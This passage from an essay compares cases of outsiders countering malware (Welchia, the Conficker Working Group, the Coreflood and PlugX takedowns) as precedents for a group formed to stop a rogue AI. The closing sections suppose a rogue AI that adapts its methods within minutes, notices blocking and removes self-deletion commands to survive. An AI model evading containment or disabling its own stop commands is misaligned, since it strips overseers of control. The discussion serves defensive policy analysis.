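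The worm also disrupted the American government. In *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, the security researcher Weaver (2003) cited a report that it had made three quarters of the Navy and Marine Corps network unusable, which he thought should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. On 23 September the State Department's system for checking visa applicants went down for nine hours, and no American embassy could issue a visa. Enterprise Systems Journal's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reported that officials did not publicly name the cause, but that a message to embassies said Welchia had been found in one facility.

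A test on a few computers would probably not have revealed the problem, because the harm came from thousands of machines acting together. The owners could have warned the author about their networks, but they didn't know anyone was planning to repair their computers. Once the worm was loose, they didn't know whom to ask to stop it. Anyone who released an AI to hunt for other AIs across the internet would face the same difficulty with a far more complicated program.

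### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, also exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a few weeks earlier, but about 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January. The worm turned infected machines into a *botnet*, a network of computers that a criminal can control remotely. Security experts feared that its author might use millions of machines to attack the internet itself.

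The machines first had to receive instructions, so every day each one used a formula to calculate 250 random-looking internet addresses and tried to contact them all. The author, who knew the formula, could register one of the addresses in advance and send orders from it. (Nobody has established who the author was, or whether there was more than one.) Researchers took the worm apart, found the formula and calculated the same lists. By registering or blocking every address first, they could keep the author from reaching the machines. They could also direct the addresses to their own servers and count the infected computers that made contact.

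The security company FireEye had already tried this against another botnet, Srizbi. It succeeded for about two weeks, but then it could no longer pay for the addresses and the criminals regained control. Early in 2009 a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker addresses a day, largely at its own expense. On 3 February Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that run address endings such as .com met in Atlanta to share the work. An FBI official and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, joined them. ICANN waived its fees, and the Chinese authorities soon agreed to block addresses ending in .cn.

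Microsoft (2009) announced the coalition and named its members on 12 February, nine days after the Atlanta meeting. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the press then began to call it the "Conficker Cabal", but InternetNews' *Microsoft Rounds Up Posse to Nab Conficker* quoted a participant who said the group used the name itself. The group later preferred "Conficker Working Group". Although its membership had been published, it vetted new members and kept some technical details private, partly because some members feared that the worm's author was reading their emails.

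The author soon responded with a new version of the worm that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 addresses a day, using the address endings of more than 100 countries. The volunteers had less than three weeks to ask all those countries for help. Most agreed, though some operators wanted a court order first and a few said their national laws forbade them to help. On 1 April the group blocked every address and nothing happened. A week later the author installed spam software and fake security warnings through another channel, in which infected machines passed files directly to each other.

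Small mistakes could be costly. Machines with the older versions tried all 250 addresses, so one missed address could give the author access to every one of them. In the new version each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000, so a single missed address would reach

500 ÷ 50,000 = 1%

of the machines on a given day. In March the volunteers failed to register at least two of the older addresses, and more machines upgraded to the new version. Nearly a million did so in all.

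The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review paid for by the Department of Homeland Security, reports that members saw keeping Conficker's author from controlling the botnet as their greatest success and not cleaning the infected machines as their greatest failure. At least five million machines were still infected, and the author was still free. The review is not an independent verdict, because it relied on interviews with 15 members, who also commented on drafts. It also acknowledges that the author doesn't seem to have tried very hard and may never have planned a major attack.

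No outside body supervised the group. Its members had suspicious-looking websites taken down when the sites' addresses appeared on the worm's lists. They closed a few legitimate sites by mistake and restored them promptly when the owners complained. The review acknowledges that some people might question their authority to do this, but calls it essential. Volunteers with full-time jobs also found it hard to hold each other responsible for errors.

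Cleaning the machines would have meant running a program on other people's computers. Rodney Joffe, a leading member who worked for the address company Neustar, complained in a Canadian newspaper that laws against doing so without permission had stopped scientists and governments from releasing the software equivalent of vaccines. Within two years, an American court allowed something close to what he wanted.

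### Removing malware with a court's permission

Coreflood was a botnet that had been stealing bank details for nearly a decade. In April 2011 the American government seized five servers that controlled it and replaced them with its own, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* describes. When an infected computer in the United States asked for instructions, the new servers told the malicious program to stop running temporarily. A federal court had authorised this with a temporary restraining order. Officials could not look at anything stored on the computers, and owners they identified could opt out and keep Coreflood running.

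The Coreflood botnet shrank by nearly 90% in the United States within weeks. One hospital network had found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*, the order gave the network's staff time to repair the damage without having to fight further data theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* reports that the FBI later removed the program from 19,000 computers after their owners agreed in writing.

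The FBI went further against PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government had used to spy on computers since at least 2014. The French security company Sekoia.io found a way to make the hackers' version of PlugX delete itself. The FBI tested the commands and confirmed that they did not harm anything else on the machine or collect its contents. From August 2024 it obtained nine warrants, and by January 2025 it had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reported that the wider campaign covered ten countries under a legal framework set up for the purpose.

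The government kept the PlugX operation quiet for about five months, until it was over. Owners learned of it afterward from their internet providers, so they could not refuse the deletion, whereas the Coreflood owners had agreed in writing. A judge had to approve the operation, but by 2025 the authorities were doing much more without owners' consent.

These operations were slow, and both programs had been active for years. The court may not have been the main cause of the delay. The Record reported that the FBI spent months identifying infected computers, which a private group would also have had to do.

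### The cases compared

| Case | Secrecy | Mandate | Oversight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Conspiracy | None, despite the name | None | Public argument | No world republic |
| Bund | A closed elite | None | Its own members only | Szilard never founded it |
| Fission research, 1939–40 | Results secret, plan known to laboratories and editors | None at first, then a scientific committee | Any author or editor could refuse | Failed in 1939, worked in 1940 |
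| Gladio | Almost total for some 40 years | From secret services | Almost none | No invasion, then exposure and scandal |
| Welchia | Unknown author, no warning | None | None | Removed Blaster but disrupted networks |
| Conficker Working Group | Members public, some details private | No legal mandate, but members ran the address system | Address operators could refuse, no regulator | Largely cut off the author, left millions of machines infected |
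| Coreflood and PlugX | Secret until the operation began or ended | Court orders and warrants | Judges, then the public | Greatly reduced one botnet, cleaned thousands of PlugX machines |

A few chosen cases can't establish a general rule, and the list is biased against secret groups because nobody could include one that succeeded and stayed hidden.

Welchia and PlugX are the most useful cases to compare, because in both, outsiders removed a harmful program from computers without asking the owners. The FBI's commands went only to machines that already had PlugX and did not spread, which explains much of the difference in results. A careful private hacker could have done the same. But the FBI, unlike Welchia's author, had to satisfy a judge, which gave it a strong reason to test the commands and limit their effects.

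### Worms, uranium and AI

Defenders had a much easier task against worms than they might have against a rogue AI, because worms do not plan. Conficker followed a fixed formula, so the volunteers could work out which addresses it would contact the next day. Only its human author could change it, and released five versions in about five months. A capable AI might change its methods within minutes, choose its contacts without any formula, and notice when someone blocked them. Coreflood and PlugX also accepted commands to stop or delete themselves, and an AI trying to survive would be unlikely to leave such a command in place.

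Nuclear precedents are also misleading because the materials for a bomb are scarce, so governments could control them even after physicists everywhere understood the principle. In early 1939 only two groups were doing the key experiment on neutrons. Far more people work on AI, and anyone can copy a released model. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but a stolen model can run on chips that are already in use. Someone attempting today what Szilard did would therefore have many more people to persuade and much less time.

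The comparison with Gladio may understate the risks of a secret counter-AI group. Gladio's members were waiting for a foreign invasion, which everyone would have noticed, whereas people waiting for a rogue AI would have to decide for themselves whether the emergency had begun. But a counter-AI group need not share the politics of Gladio's recruits or store lethal weapons, so a scandal like the Italian one is not inevitable.

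### What the Conficker case concedes

Volunteers can sometimes act faster than governments, as defenders of informal groups argue. The Conficker group had been blocking addresses for weeks before staff from the American government's computer emergency team joined its mailing list in mid-March. One member described the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", though federal money had paid for some of the research on the worm. Several members thought that American leadership would have made it harder to work with other countries. The group brought in more than 100 countries in three weeks, which a treaty probably could not have done.

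The group also did some good without clear legal authority. If it had always waited for permission, many addresses would have been left open to the worm's author, because the lists changed daily and even a one-day wait for a court order could have been too long. Supporters of a counter-AI group can fairly cite this against the view that only officials should respond to an emergency.

The volunteers who fought the Conficker worm succeeded because they included the companies that ran the internet's address system. Those companies could block addresses without breaking into anything. A similar group for rogue AI would consist of developers, cloud companies, chip owners and network operators. It could not be secret, because it would have to ask hundreds of strangers for help. It would also need money and staff, since the Conficker volunteers were exhausted after a few months. One volunteer thought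 that if two such worms had come at once, "one of them would have gotten past us".

Members told the Rendon Group that two or three paid staff might have prevented some of the mistakes. Piscitello, who worked on security at ICANN, wanted formal arrangements to support voluntary groups without replacing them, because strict official structures might exclude useful people. ICANN has since created a fast emergency procedure. Companies that run address endings can use it to request a temporary exemption from their contracts, or to request approval for action they have already taken.
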